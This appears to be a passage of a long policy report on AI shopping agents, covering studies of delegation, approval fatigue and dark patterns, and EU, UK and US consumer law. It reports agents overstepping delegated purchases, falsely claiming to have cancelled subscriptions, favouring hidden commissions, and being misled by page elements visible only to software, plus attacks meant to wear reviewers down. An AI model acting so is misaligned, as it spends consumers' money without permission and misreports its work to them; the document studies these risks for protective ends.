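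An agent that correctly guesses a consumer's taste may still lack permission to spend their money. In *Preference Is Not Permission*, Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) asked 15 people to play shoppers with given profiles and say how far an agent could go without checking with them. In the most favourable cases, the item suited the shopper, had a normal price and could be returned, and the product information answered their main concern. Participants still withheld permission for automatic purchase in 37 of 63 judgments, and in 33 of those they wanted the agent to confirm first. Two participants had co-written the study, but the others also withheld permission in most of their judgments. AI models were much less cautious. When the researchers told 16 models that the user had delegated the purchase and didn't want interruptions, the models went ahead 89% of the time even when the item was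 a poor match for the shopper's taste.

### How people check an agent's work

People check less when they get a complete answer. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by comparing cargo space with length, using either ordinary search or an AI search tool. The AI group took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for the ordinary search group, and the two groups were about equally accurate on four routine pairs. On a fifth pair, the AI tool often gave the wrong cargo space. Only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search, yet the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

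In a second experiment with 120 people, highlighting doubtful figures in red raised accuracy on the hard question from 26% to 53%. These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-3, so they don't show how often current tools make mistakes. But more reliable tools may give people less reason to look for the mistakes that remain.

Supervising an agent has mixed effects on how well people avoid dark patterns. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), 22 people did eight web tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Each task contained a dark pattern, and participants could pause the recording or skip the rest if they disagreed with the agent. The paper's text reports that supervision helped in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows improvement in ten, no change in four and worse results in two. The largest gain was for preselected options, which 33% of people avoided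 alone and 80% avoided while supervising. Operator may have contributed to that gain, because it had stopped to ask the user when the researchers tested it on that task.

The supervisors had this protection but a narrower view. They reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when working alone, a small difference in a small study. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the site and realised that they might be too small.

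Past success also discourages checking. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then had 36 people supervise a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily found mistakes that caused a visible failure, but often missed the others while feeling confident. Most bad purchases cause no visible failure, because a product such as an overpriced kettle still works.

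### What people approve when an agent asks

A confirmation request should help with silent mistakes because it makes the consumer look at the agent's action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 US adults from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and spending. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them.

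One group decided on every action. Another saw only the ten actions that an AI model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. The rest set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The table shows how often people approved an unrequested action when the agent asked them about it.

| Unrequested action | Asked about everything | Asked about flagged actions | Asked under their own rules |
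|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven unrequested actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The people who set rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they usually said yes. People who chose "never" saw no prompts, which may explain part of the gap with the other groups, but it can't explain the gap for spending. Of the 35 people who set rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending, and 19 of them approved the insurance. Even if the other four are counted as refusing, 54% of the group approved it, compared with 35% of the people who decided on everything.

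Approving an unrequested action isn't necessarily a mistake, since some travellers may have been glad of the insurance. But before the session, Yan asked participants how an agent should handle particular actions, and when an "ask" rule later brought up unrequested actions they had said the agent should never take, they still approved them in 24 of 56 cases. All three groups nevertheless reported feeling in control. The day was scripted and nobody's own money was at stake, so people might be stricter with real purchases, or more careless after months of them.

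### Too few prompts or too many

An agent that never asks for approval can spend money on something the consumer would have refused, but consumers who are asked every time get used to tapping "yes", a habit known as approval fatigue. The best figures on this habit come from programmers using coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because most prompts probably concern safe commands.

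Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is more informative. According to the software blog Hyrax, people caught 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% overall. Anthropic was using the data to promote automatic review, and a strange command is harder to judge than a basket of groceries. But the decline within a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

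Fewer prompts can give consumers more protection. Suppose an agent is about to make 100 unwanted purchases. If it asks about every purchase, the consumer sees all 100 but is so tired of prompts that they stop only 5%, or five. If it asks only about the riskier ones, the consumer might see 80 and stop 17% of those, or about 14. Both results are poor, and the second depends on the agent recognising which purchases are risky.

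*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files, and automatic approval played a part in 80. Some users had chosen a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. A merchant could, for instance, wear a consumer down by making an agent ask about several trivial delivery options before an expensive one.

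Shimizu and colleagues tested agents that asked for confirmation of only some purchases. Before each purchase, a separate model checked whether the product information answered the shopper's stated concern, and made the agent ask if it didn't. Even when the agents had very permissive instructions, this stopped every purchase with weak evidence and needed 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if the agents had always asked. The test favored this method, because the researchers had removed or obscured exactly the information that the checker looked for.

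The right moment to ask also varies from person to person. A simple statistical model fitted to 30 to 40 of someone's own answers typically predicted 79% of their other decisions about whether an agent could buy automatically. But for the one participant who judged every case, a model trained on either clothing or hotels was right 83% to 91% of the time within that category and only about 31% of the time in the other. An agent that learns when to ask may therefore need dozens of answers for each type of shopping, and it would still be inferring what the consumer would permit.

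Another option is to ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so they seem to read plans more carefully than individual steps. For a shopper, the equivalent might be one review of the month's proposed orders, with the two or three unusual ones at the top. The European Commission's three proposed autonomy settings involve the same trade-off between too many confirmations and too few.

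The content of the request matters too. In Yan's study, every prompt described the action and any amount in plain language, but none mentioned that the user hadn't asked for the action. Participants in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* wanted to know what the agent had inspected and why it had picked a product, and one asked for the top three choices. Showing three kettles instead of one would restore some knowledge of the alternatives, but it would use up some of the time that delegation saves.

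### What people say they will delegate

Surveys suggest that most people want help with shopping but prefer to make the final decision themselves. *Australians embrace AI shopping tools, not checkout* (Tarre, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 online shoppers published by the e-commerce software company Commerce and by PayPal Australia. Of those surveyed, 63% were interested in trying an AI shopping agent, but only 4% wanted AI assistance when paying. The 4% figure is more striking because both companies have a commercial interest in agents.

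Shimizu and colleagues cite a larger survey of 25,590 people, 74% of whom would delegate routine shopping tasks, but only about one in ten of whom would let an agent complete a purchase on its own. This is probably the Accenture survey that Hale (2026) covered in June in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, since it had the same one-in-ten result. The 74% figure is less certain, because in Hale's headline it is the share who trust a personal agent more than their best friend. Accenture advises companies on adopting AI, so it too has an interest in the subject.

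Between April and July 2026, university researchers ran a more detailed survey of 289 US adults who had used AI, asking each about nine of 45 tasks (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*). In 15% of answers people wanted AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none of it. Full automation was more popular for travel (21%) and personal finance (17%) than for mental health (10%). Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of wanting more automation, and expected savings also predicted it. Concern about privacy made no measurable difference once the researchers accounted for other factors.

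Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want to keep oversight or final authority, but their coding of written comments only modestly supports this. About 66% of comments asked the AI to help or work alongside the person and 48% asked it to carry out the task, while only 9% explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. Many people may not have mentioned having a final say because they took it for granted.

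These surveys measure what people expect to want. Yan's participants were also cautious beforehand, but they then approved much of what the agent proposed. Shoppers who say today that they don't want AI involved at the checkout may change their minds after an agent has handled twenty orders well.

### How an agent could give consumers more control

The losses described so far are losses only if consumers would otherwise have compared, checked and cancelled for themselves, and often they wouldn't have. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2023) found that cancellations rose sharply when a customer's payment card was replaced and the subscription no longer renewed by itself.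 It estimated that customers' inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service.

An agent can read every clause of a contract and remember every renewal date. It could warn a customer a week before a free trial ends, or notice that nobody has watched a streaming service since March. Someone who pays $30 a month for flowers they no longer want would gain control by delegating the cancellation, even without learning how the florist's website works.

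An agent may also withstand pressure that wears people down. In Liu's cancellation tests, no agent accepted a discount or pause that the user had ruled out in advance. The customer decided once and didn't have to defend the decision five times. A consumer can set a spending limit while calm and have the agent apply it during a sale.

People who now shop least effectively may gain the most from delegating. *Agentic AI and consumers* argues that households with less time, confidence or capacity find it hardest to compare tariffs, switch providers and resolve complaints, and that agents could do much of this work for them. The CMA offers no measurements, but the argument is plausible. A carer with ten free minutes in the evening never had time to learn much about the energy market, and so gives up very little knowledge of it by delegating.

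But these consumers may also be the least able to notice when an agent fails. Some agents in Liu's tests told users that they had cancelled a subscription when they hadn't. One person in Wheeler and colleagues' survey wanted a subscription agent to show proof that it had cancelled. For someone with little time, a confirmation from the merchant may be more useful than many requests for approval, because it lets them check the result without supervising the work.

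### Whether willing delegation is a loss of autonomy

Suppose the coffee agent works perfectly for ten years. The consumer is happy with it but can no longer say which coffees they like or what a bag should cost. Whether they have lost autonomy depends on what autonomy is.

In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2015) argues that deciding to leave a choice to someone else is a choice that deserves respect. He discusses "predictive shopping", in which a seller uses data to send people goods before they ask for them. He argues that forcing people to choose when they would rather not can be paternalistic, although active choosing is better when people need to learn or can't trust whoever sets the default. On this view, the coffee drinker has lost nothing important as long as they can trust the agent and stop it at any time. They can't trust an agent that secretly favours a sponsor, because they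 didn't agree to that.

Brenncke's account is harder to satisfy because it ties consumer autonomy to making an informed decision, and the coffee drinker makes none about any particular bag. Choosing to use the agent could count as the informed decision, but only if the consumer knows how the agent ranks products, who pays its provider and how to undo an order, and few people will know all that.

In *Toward an Ethics of AI Assistants*, Danaher (2018) considers the objections that relying on assistants weakens people's minds and takes away their autonomy. He finds some legitimate concerns but no decisive argument against it. For him, it matters whether an activity is valuable in itself or only for its results. Buying dishwasher tablets is worth doing only for the tablets, while choosing a present for a friend is worth doing partly for the thought it takes. Wheeler and colleagues found that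 people make a similar distinction, since those who worried that automating a task would make life less fulfilling wanted less automation. On this account, someone who used to enjoy trying new coffees has lost something after ten years of letting an agent choose, even if every bag was good, while someone who only wanted caffeine has not.

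## How existing consumer law judges manipulation

Under most of the relevant laws in Europe and the United States, courts consider whether a business's conduct would lead an ordinary customer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, so they can judge a sale without a theory of autonomy. Legislators wrote these laws for people who read pages and click buttons. When someone delegates a purchase to an AI agent, a court also has to decide whether the person's or the agent's reading and decision count.

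### The EU's main test

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) covers almost anything a business does to promote, sell or supply a product to consumers, including after the sale. It contains four tests, and a court or regulator usually starts with the most specific:

1. **The blacklist.** An annex lists practices that are always unfair, whatever their effect. One is falsely stating that an offer will last only a very short time in order to rush customers into a decision.
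2. **Misleading practices.** A business misleads by giving false information, or by presenting true information deceptively, about matters such as the price, the product's main features or the motives for the sales pitch. It can also mislead by hiding information that the customer needs, or by disguising a commercial purpose.
3. **Aggressive practices.** A business acts aggressively if it significantly impairs the customer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, which means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure.
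4. **The general clause.** Any other practice is unfair if it materially distorts customers' economic behaviour and falls short of professional diligence, the skill and care that customers can reasonably expect from an honest trader.

Outside the blacklist, the practice must also be likely to change a transactional decision. The term includes decisions to keep a product, cancel a contract or do nothing, so a customer who gives up on cancelling and keeps a subscription has made one. When the florist's chatbot invents an account review, it gives false information about the customer's right to cancel. Its repeated questions could also count as aggressive, because the directive treats persistence and disproportionate barriers to ending a contract as relevant factors.

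A business can also break the directive by presenting true information deceptively, because a practice can be misleading "even if the information is factually correct". Courts can order the business to stop without proof of intention, negligence or actual loss. This matters when software has arrived at a misleading layout or reply by trial and error, because the business may not have intended to mislead anyone.

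For practices outside the blacklist, the benchmark is the average consumer, who is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A judge decides how this imaginary consumer would typically react and doesn't need a survey. If a business targets a particular group, the benchmark becomes an average member of that group. The same applies if the business could foresee that a practice would affect only people who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity.

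The EU's Court of Justice has allowed judges to take into account that the average consumer may have cognitive biases. The case, *Compass Banca* (2024), concerned an Italian lender that offered loans together with unrelated insurance. Judges need evidence that a bias would materially distort a reasonably attentive person's behaviour, so experiments on people could help a regulator prove a case. It is unclear whether experiments on AI agents would also help.

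### Two newer EU rules with a narrower reach

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act (2022) bans dark patterns on online platforms. Platforms may not design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban covers only platforms that store and publish other people's content, such as marketplaces and social networks, so it does not apply to a florist's own website. It also exempts most small companies.

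Article 25 also excludes any practice that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the EU's data protection law already covers. This excludes most dark patterns in shopping and leaves mainly deception that isn't tied to a sale. For example, the European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for three breaches of the Act, including selling "verified" ticks that misled users about which accounts were authentic.

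Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act (2024) bans some manipulation by AI systems, and breaches can cost a company up to 7% of its worldwide turnover. The ban has four elements:

- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
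- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

An agent that talks someone into a ruinous loan might meet all four conditions, but one that sells them a slightly worse kettle would not meet the last. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) calls the provision comparatively vague and notes that its application to shopping agents is untested.

### The British version

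The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 keeps the directive's structure. It bans misleading actions, misleading omissions, aggressive practices and breaches of professional diligence when they are likely to change the average consumer's transactional decision, and it has its own blacklist. These rules took effect in April 2025.

The Act is stricter about missing information than the directive. If an offer leaves out certain facts, such as the full price including compulsory fees, the omission is unfair even if it would not have changed anyone's decision. A shop that reveals a compulsory packing fee only at the checkout breaks this rule whether a person or an agent reads the page. The Act also lets the CMA decide, without first going to court, that a business has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

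### The American tests

*Towards an Empowerment-Based Regulation of Dark Patterns* (Lechevalier, 2024) describes the European framework as relatively precise and American lawmakers as more restrained. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, relies on two broad standards in the FTC Act and on narrower laws such as the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA).

| Rule | What makes a practice unlawful | Where it applies |
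|---|---|---|
| Deception, FTC Act | A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point that matters to their decision | Most businesses |
| Unfairness, FTC Act | The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it | Most businesses |
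| ROSCA (2010) | The seller fails to disclose the material terms clearly before taking billing details, to get express informed consent before charging, or to offer a simple way to stop the charges | Online subscriptions and other offers that treat silence as agreement to pay |
| California's consumer privacy law | The interface substantially subverts or impairs a user's autonomy, decision-making or choice, in which case the user's agreement is not valid consent | Consent to uses of personal data |

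California's rule is the only one of the four that defines dark patterns by name. Whether an interface counts as one depends on its effect, and under the state's regulations the designer's intent is not decisive. But the rule covers consent about personal data, so it would not cancel the purchase of an unwanted vase.

### The Amazon Prime case

The FTC's case against Amazon shows how these tests apply to a design aimed at people. In June 2023 the agency sued over Prime, Amazon's paid membership. It alleged that shoppers at the checkout could easily find the button to enroll but struggled to find the option to buy without joining. It also alleged that some purchase buttons did not make clear that they started a subscription. To cancel, members had to go through a process that Amazon staff called "Iliad", after Homer's long epic. The process took four pages, six clicks and fifteen options,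 according to the FTC.

The agency argued that charging people without their informed consent was unfair under the FTC Act and that Amazon had broken all three of ROSCA's requirements. On 17 September 2025, before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the disclosure requirement by collecting billing details before disclosing Prime's terms. That ruling depended only on the order of the two steps. He left a jury to decide whether shoppers had given informed consent and whether cancelling was simple.

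The jury never answered those questions, because Amazon settled on 25 September, in the first week of the trial. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to give shoppers a clear button to decline Prime and make cancelling as easy as joining. ROSCA made the penalty possible, since the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first breach of the FTC Act's broad standards.

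The ruling on disclosure would still apply if an agent had filled in the form, because the order of the steps would be the same. The consent requirement is harder to apply. If an agent clicks a misleading button and starts a Prime membership, a court has to decide whether the agent's click can count as the customer's "express informed consent."

### When the provider's agent hides a commission

Suppose an agent recommends kettle B over the slightly better kettle A because B earns the agent's provider an undisclosed $2 commission, and the consumer approves the purchase. Under existing law, it is easy to identify the consumer as the person misled, because the provider is a trader, the consumer is its customer, and the consumer made the final decision after reading a biased recommendation.

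The clearest breach occurs if a provider advertises its agent as independent but the agent sends consumers to the traders that pay the most. The European Law Institute, a non-profit organisation of lawyers and legal scholars, concludes in its interim report *EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023) that such a claim is likely to be a misleading action. The consumer could claim compensation, but the directive's other remedies, a price reduction or an end to the contract, would help against the provider only if the consumer pays for the agent.

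A provider that promises nothing and stays silent is harder to hold liable, but several rules may apply. In 2019 the European Parliament and Council amended the directive to require businesses that let consumers search for products from different traders to disclose the main factors behind the ranking. They also banned outright search results that hide a payment, which can include an extra commission, made specifically for a higher position. A shop that pays every agent the same standard fee might escape this ban, but a provider that ranks an offer higher because of its commission probably would not.

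Both rules are written for consumers who receive search results. Busch considers the disclosure rule technology-neutral enough to cover recommendations by agents. The European Law Institute agrees for cases where the agent presents a list and the consumer chooses from it. If the agent simply buys B, there may be no list to attach a disclosure to. The Institute therefore proposes an explicit duty to disclose conflicts of interest.

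The provider could also argue that disclosure would have made no difference, citing Salvi and colleagues' book experiment, in which a warning and "Sponsored" labels had no statistically significant effect on what people chose. But that experiment measured choices among books, while a hidden commission also affects the earlier decision to trust the agent. Many people who would accept a recommended kettle might have chosen a different agent if they had known how the first one ranked kettles. The directive also covers that decision, at least when the agent is a paid service.

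B being a good kettle is not a defence. The directive's test is whether the consumer would have decided differently, even if the decision they made was not much worse. The difficulty is proving that the agent would otherwise have recommended A.

Under US law, hiding the commission could be deceptive if reasonable consumers would expect neutral advice and the payment would matter to them. It could also be unfair. Each buyer loses very little, but the FTC can treat a small harm to many people as substantial, and consumers can't easily avoid a bias they can't see. The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* points out that existing rules on unfair practices and undisclosed endorsements give enforcers tools against AI agents.

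### When a false countdown misleads only the agent

Suppose a florist puts a false countdown in its page's code, where agents can read it but people can't see it. According to the countdown, the price of a $42 bouquet will rise to $60 in five minutes. A consumer has allowed their agent to spend up to $50 on flowers without asking. The agent stops searching and orders the bouquet, although another shop sells the same one for $34.

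In this example, no person read the florist's false countdown, and the only human decision was to let the agent buy flowers. If the agent had repeated the countdown to the consumer and asked for approval, the florist would have misled a person, and the ordinary rules would apply.

One way to close the gap is to attribute the agent's actions to the consumer. The European Law Institute starts from this principle, so the order counts as the consumer's own. Under the directive, a practice can be misleading either because it contains false information or because it deceives the average consumer. The countdown is false, so it is misleading if it was also likely to change the average consumer's decision.

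That raises the problem of whose reasonableness counts. A judge could choose among three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Likely result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person who reads the same words | The countdown is misleading, as it would be on an ordinary page | Would not cover tricks that work only on software |
| An average member of the group that shops through agents | Depends on how agents usually respond | The law would have to treat the users of very different agents as one group |
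| An average agent | Depends on tests of current models | The answer could change with every software update |

The experiments suggest that an "average agent" benchmark would be especially unworkable. Ersoy and colleagues found that susceptibility varied widely even among agent programs running on the same model. In Li and colleagues' tests, scarcity and social proof hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol. Under that benchmark, the same countdown could be unlawful in spring and lawful in autumn because providers had improved their models. The florist would also benefit from other companies' work to make agents safer.

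The European Law Institute prefers to keep the human standard. It reasons that any practice that would have impaired a person's decision remains covered when an agent encounters it, while practices targeted specifically at agents might not be. A countdown in plain words would therefore be covered, but a product photo with pixels altered to make software misread it might not be, because a person would not notice the change. Busch gives such altered images as an example of tricks that can fool software but have no effect on people.

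The countdown is simpler to challenge under the blacklist, which doesn't involve the average consumer. But the blacklist bans false claims about time made to rush *consumers*, so a court would still have to accept that rushing a consumer's agent is the same thing. The Institute argues that courts should treat functionally equivalent practices alike, but accepts that this won't work for tricks that differ significantly from everything on the list.

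Neither of the newer EU rules covers this case. Article 25 protects users of platforms, and the florist's own shop is not a platform. The AI Act's ban applies to AI systems that manipulate people, but here a web page manipulates an AI system.

In the United States, the FTC's unfairness test fits better than its deception test because it doesn't require anyone to be misled. The agency has long used unfairness against conduct that consumers never see. In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), for example, a federal appeals court allowed it to pursue a hotel group over poor data security. The florist's customer overpaid by $8, and the false countdown brought no offsetting benefit to anyone. The florist's best defence would be that the customer could reasonably have avoided the loss by requiring approval for each order. That argument is weak if most people buy agents to avoid such approvals, but no court appears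 to have ruled on it.

### Whether telling the agent counts as telling the consumer

Consumer law also relies on disclosure, and an agent can receive information that the consumer never sees. Suppose the florist's page says that the order renews every month. The agent reads this, orders the bouquet and doesn't mention the renewal.

Under the European Law Institute's analysis, the florist has met its duty to inform the consumer. EU law requires a trader to provide information but doesn't require the consumer to read it, so it makes no difference that the agent handled the information instead. If the agent picks up wrong information elsewhere, the consumer's complaint is against the agent's provider. The Institute would also require traders to publish the information in machine-readable form.

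The reverse can also happen, where the florist gives a false price but the agent corrects it by checking other sources. The consumer would lose nothing and probably have no claim to compensation. Regulators could still punish the florist, because its duty does not depend on how clever its customers' agents are. This protects people who shop without agents, since they see the same false price.

But treating the agent's knowledge as the consumer's can weaken consumer protection. A florist could bury an unattractive term on page 40, knowing that the agent will read it and the consumer won't. If courts came to expect the average consumer to use an agent that reads everything, people without one would lose protection too. The Institute tries to prevent this by keeping traders' duties the same for everyone.

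Rules that require a specific human action are harder to adapt. The EU's Consumer Rights Directive (2011) requires online buyers to acknowledge explicitly that an order obliges them to pay, usually by clicking a clearly labelled button. Busch finds it unclear whether an agent can do this for the consumer. Some agents order through a direct software connection to the shop and never encounter a button. Freshfields' *Digital Fitness Check and Digital Fairness Act Part 6* (2025) argues that traders should not have to meet the button requirement for automated contracts. The law firm also notes that German courts ruled against "dash buttons", small devices that reorder a household product when pressed, because they did not properly inform buyers about the goods and the price.

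### Whether consumer law needs to be "agent-ready"

Busch argues that EU consumer law assumes people make the purchases, an assumption so obvious that legislators rarely state it. He wants the law to be "agent-ready", so that it still protects consumers when software acts between them and the trader. He considers three gaps especially urgent. EU law has no clear rules on whether contracts made through agents are valid, has no provision that protects agents from manipulation, and does not settle whether an agent can acknowledge a duty to pay.

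Busch proposes a gradual remedy. The Commission could first publish guidance on how the existing directives apply to agents, while legislators close the worst gaps. Once common technical standards emerge, lawmakers could build consumer rights into them, for example by requiring a software connection for withdrawing from a contract alongside today's withdrawal button. Busch also suggests stricter design rules where no person checks the purchase, such as compulsory confirmation above a certain price. He wrote in July 2026, while the Commission was still preparing its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act.

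Busch presumes that agents will be immune to confirmshaming and may resist false urgency better than people, though he calls this benefit "plausible but unproven". But in DECEPTICON, Cuvin and colleagues found that false urgency misled the agents they tested far more often than it misled people. This strengthens Busch's case for protecting agents, since even familiar tricks can work better on them than on their owners.

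The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* (2026) also urges regulators to act now. Others think the existing principles are mostly enough. Freshfields says the main EU directives have "a relatively high readiness" for automated contracts because they don't depend on a particular technology. It expects targeted additions and suggests removing some formal requirements. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, goes further, arguing that "there is no absence of rules: the problem lies in uneven enforcement." It was commenting on digital consumer law in general, and its members would bear the cost of new rules.

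The two sides are closer than their slogans suggest. The European Law Institute itself judged the directives "almost" ready and in need of mostly minor adjustments. Busch helped to lead the Institute's project, so his views and its findings don't independently support each other. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to trust courts to stretch words such as "consumer" and "informed decision" to cover agents, or to write agents into the law before the cases arrive. Waiting avoids rules for products that may never exist, but it would leave businesses that want to build agents, and regulators that want to protect agents from manipulation, uncertain about the law for years.

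In 2025 the European Law Institute turned its analysis into draft legislation, the *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, which has no legal force. Article 12 would make providers disclose possible conflicts of interest, and Article 23 would ban online interfaces that are likely to distort an assistant's ability to perform its tasks. At the launch event described in *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), the European Commission official Dirk Staudenmayer welcomed the greater legal certainty but warned that some provisions might be too rigid and hold back innovation.

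That warning is a weak objection to a ban on manipulating agents, because honest shops don't need to manipulate them. Existing law is already fairly strong against hidden commissions, so a new rule would mostly clarify the duty to disclose them. The law is much weaker against tricks that only software can perceive, so an explicit ban would add more there.

Such a ban would still need a way to tell manipulation from an agent's ordinary mistakes. A weak agent can choose the wrong bouquet on a page with no dark patterns, and the florist shouldn't be held responsible for that. A regulator could run the same agent on the page with and without the suspect element, as Cuvin and colleagues did with their control pages. If the agent finds the $34 bouquet only when the countdown is gone, the regulator can show that the countdown changed the purchase without deciding what an average agent would do.

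## The European Union's proposed rules for agents that make contracts

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would add rules on agents to EU consumer law for the first time. The Act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, carry its tests over into a new regulation and add a chapter on digital practices. Articles 26 and 27 of that chapter cover software that makes contracts for consumers. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can amend any part of the proposal and must agree on a text before it becomes law.

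A regulation applies directly, so one text would replace the 27 national versions needed to put a directive into effect. Dolejš writes in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, an article in the Czech trade press, that the regulation would bind any business that targets consumers in the EU, whatever its size or location. A Californian provider would therefore have to follow the rules when offering its agent to someone in Prague.

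### How agents entered the proposal

The Act grew out of a "fitness check" of three consumer directives, which the Commission began in 2022 and published in October 2024. The Commission found that the core laws were still relevant but had only partly achieved their aims, according to the European Parliament's *Digital Fairness Act* page.

AI agents were not an early priority for the Digital Fairness Act. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission consults on Digital Fairness Act* (2025) lists problems including false urgency and other dark patterns, addictive design, and targeting that exploits people's vulnerabilities. The Commission president's instructions to the incoming consumer commissioner in September 2024 named similar problems, along with influencer marketing. In August 2025, Tamim's *Digital Fairness Act Newsletter* reported that a paper had called for the Act to regulate agentic AI.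 According to Dolejš, the Commission's impact assessment later drew on Busch's research into agents.

### Which agents the rules cover

Article 3 defines an "automated system" as software that can act and make decisions with legal effects for its user, such as concluding a contract, without needing a human to intervene. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), an analysis by the law firm William Fry, explains that this includes AI systems under human oversight. An agent that can pay for a kettle is therefore covered even if its user approves every purchase, but a chatbot that can only recommend one does not seem to be.

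The definition doesn't depend on the AI Act's definition of AI. Dolejš reports that another law firm, Bristows, thinks it may cover simple tools that follow fixed rules. A program that orders dishwasher tablets on the first of every month could be covered.

Article 26 applies to traders that make these systems available to consumers, so it covers a shop's own assistant as well as an independent agent. It does not cover providers that influence consumers only through advice. If ChatGPT recommends a kettle and the consumer then buys it directly from the shop, the general rules on misleading practices and paid rankings still apply, but Article 26 probably does not.

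### The three autonomy settings

Article 26 would work like this for someone who wants an agent to keep the kitchen stocked with coffee:

1. **Choosing a setting.** When first using the agent, the consumer must expressly choose whether to confirm every contract, only some contracts, or none. For the middle setting, the consumer sets the criteria, such as a maximum price or how long the choice lasts.
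2. **Keeping a record.** The provider confirms the choice in a form that the consumer can keep, such as an email.
3. **Confirming an order.** If the setting calls for confirmation, the agent must first present the main information about the contract, including the price and the seller's identity.
4. **Changing the setting.** The consumer can switch to another setting at any time, using controls that are easy to find and understand.
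5. **Disclosing a conflict.** If the provider receives a payment for proposing the contract, or has a conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent must disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation. This duty, in Article 26(4)(b), applies whatever setting the consumer chose.

The middle setting could suit the coffee drinker. They might let the agent buy bags for up to €12 over the next three months and have it ask about anything else. The time limit would make them reconsider the arrangement before it ran for ten years. But people who get many requests can approve them carelessly, as they did in Yan's experiment, where those who wrote their own rules mostly chose "ask" and then usually said yes.

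The provider designs the screen where the consumer makes this choice, and may prefer fewer interruptions. It could show "Buy without asking me" as a large green button and the other two settings as grey links. Article 10 of the proposal, which bans manipulative interfaces, would apply to that screen. Article 29 would also apply, as it bans any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter, according to *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026).

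A strict reading of the three-way choice would also oblige every provider to offer full autonomy, which would be odd for a consumer protection law. OpenAI's Wallet, which is available only in the United States, requires a security check for every purchase, and a provider whose agent is easy to mislead has good reason to require one. Parliament and the Council could avoid the problem by letting providers offer less autonomy than the consumer wants, but not more.

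Before the proposal came out, Busch suggested requiring confirmation above a certain price when no person checks the purchase. Article 26 instead lets the consumer decide whether to set a price limit. This accommodates people who want to delegate completely, but it gives no extra protection to someone who hurriedly gives an agent full autonomy.

### One kettle with and without a commission

Suppose a consumer has given an agent full autonomy and asks it for a good kettle under €50. The agent finds kettle A, which scores 80 for fit and earns the agent's provider nothing, and kettle B, which scores 76 and earns the provider a €2 commission.

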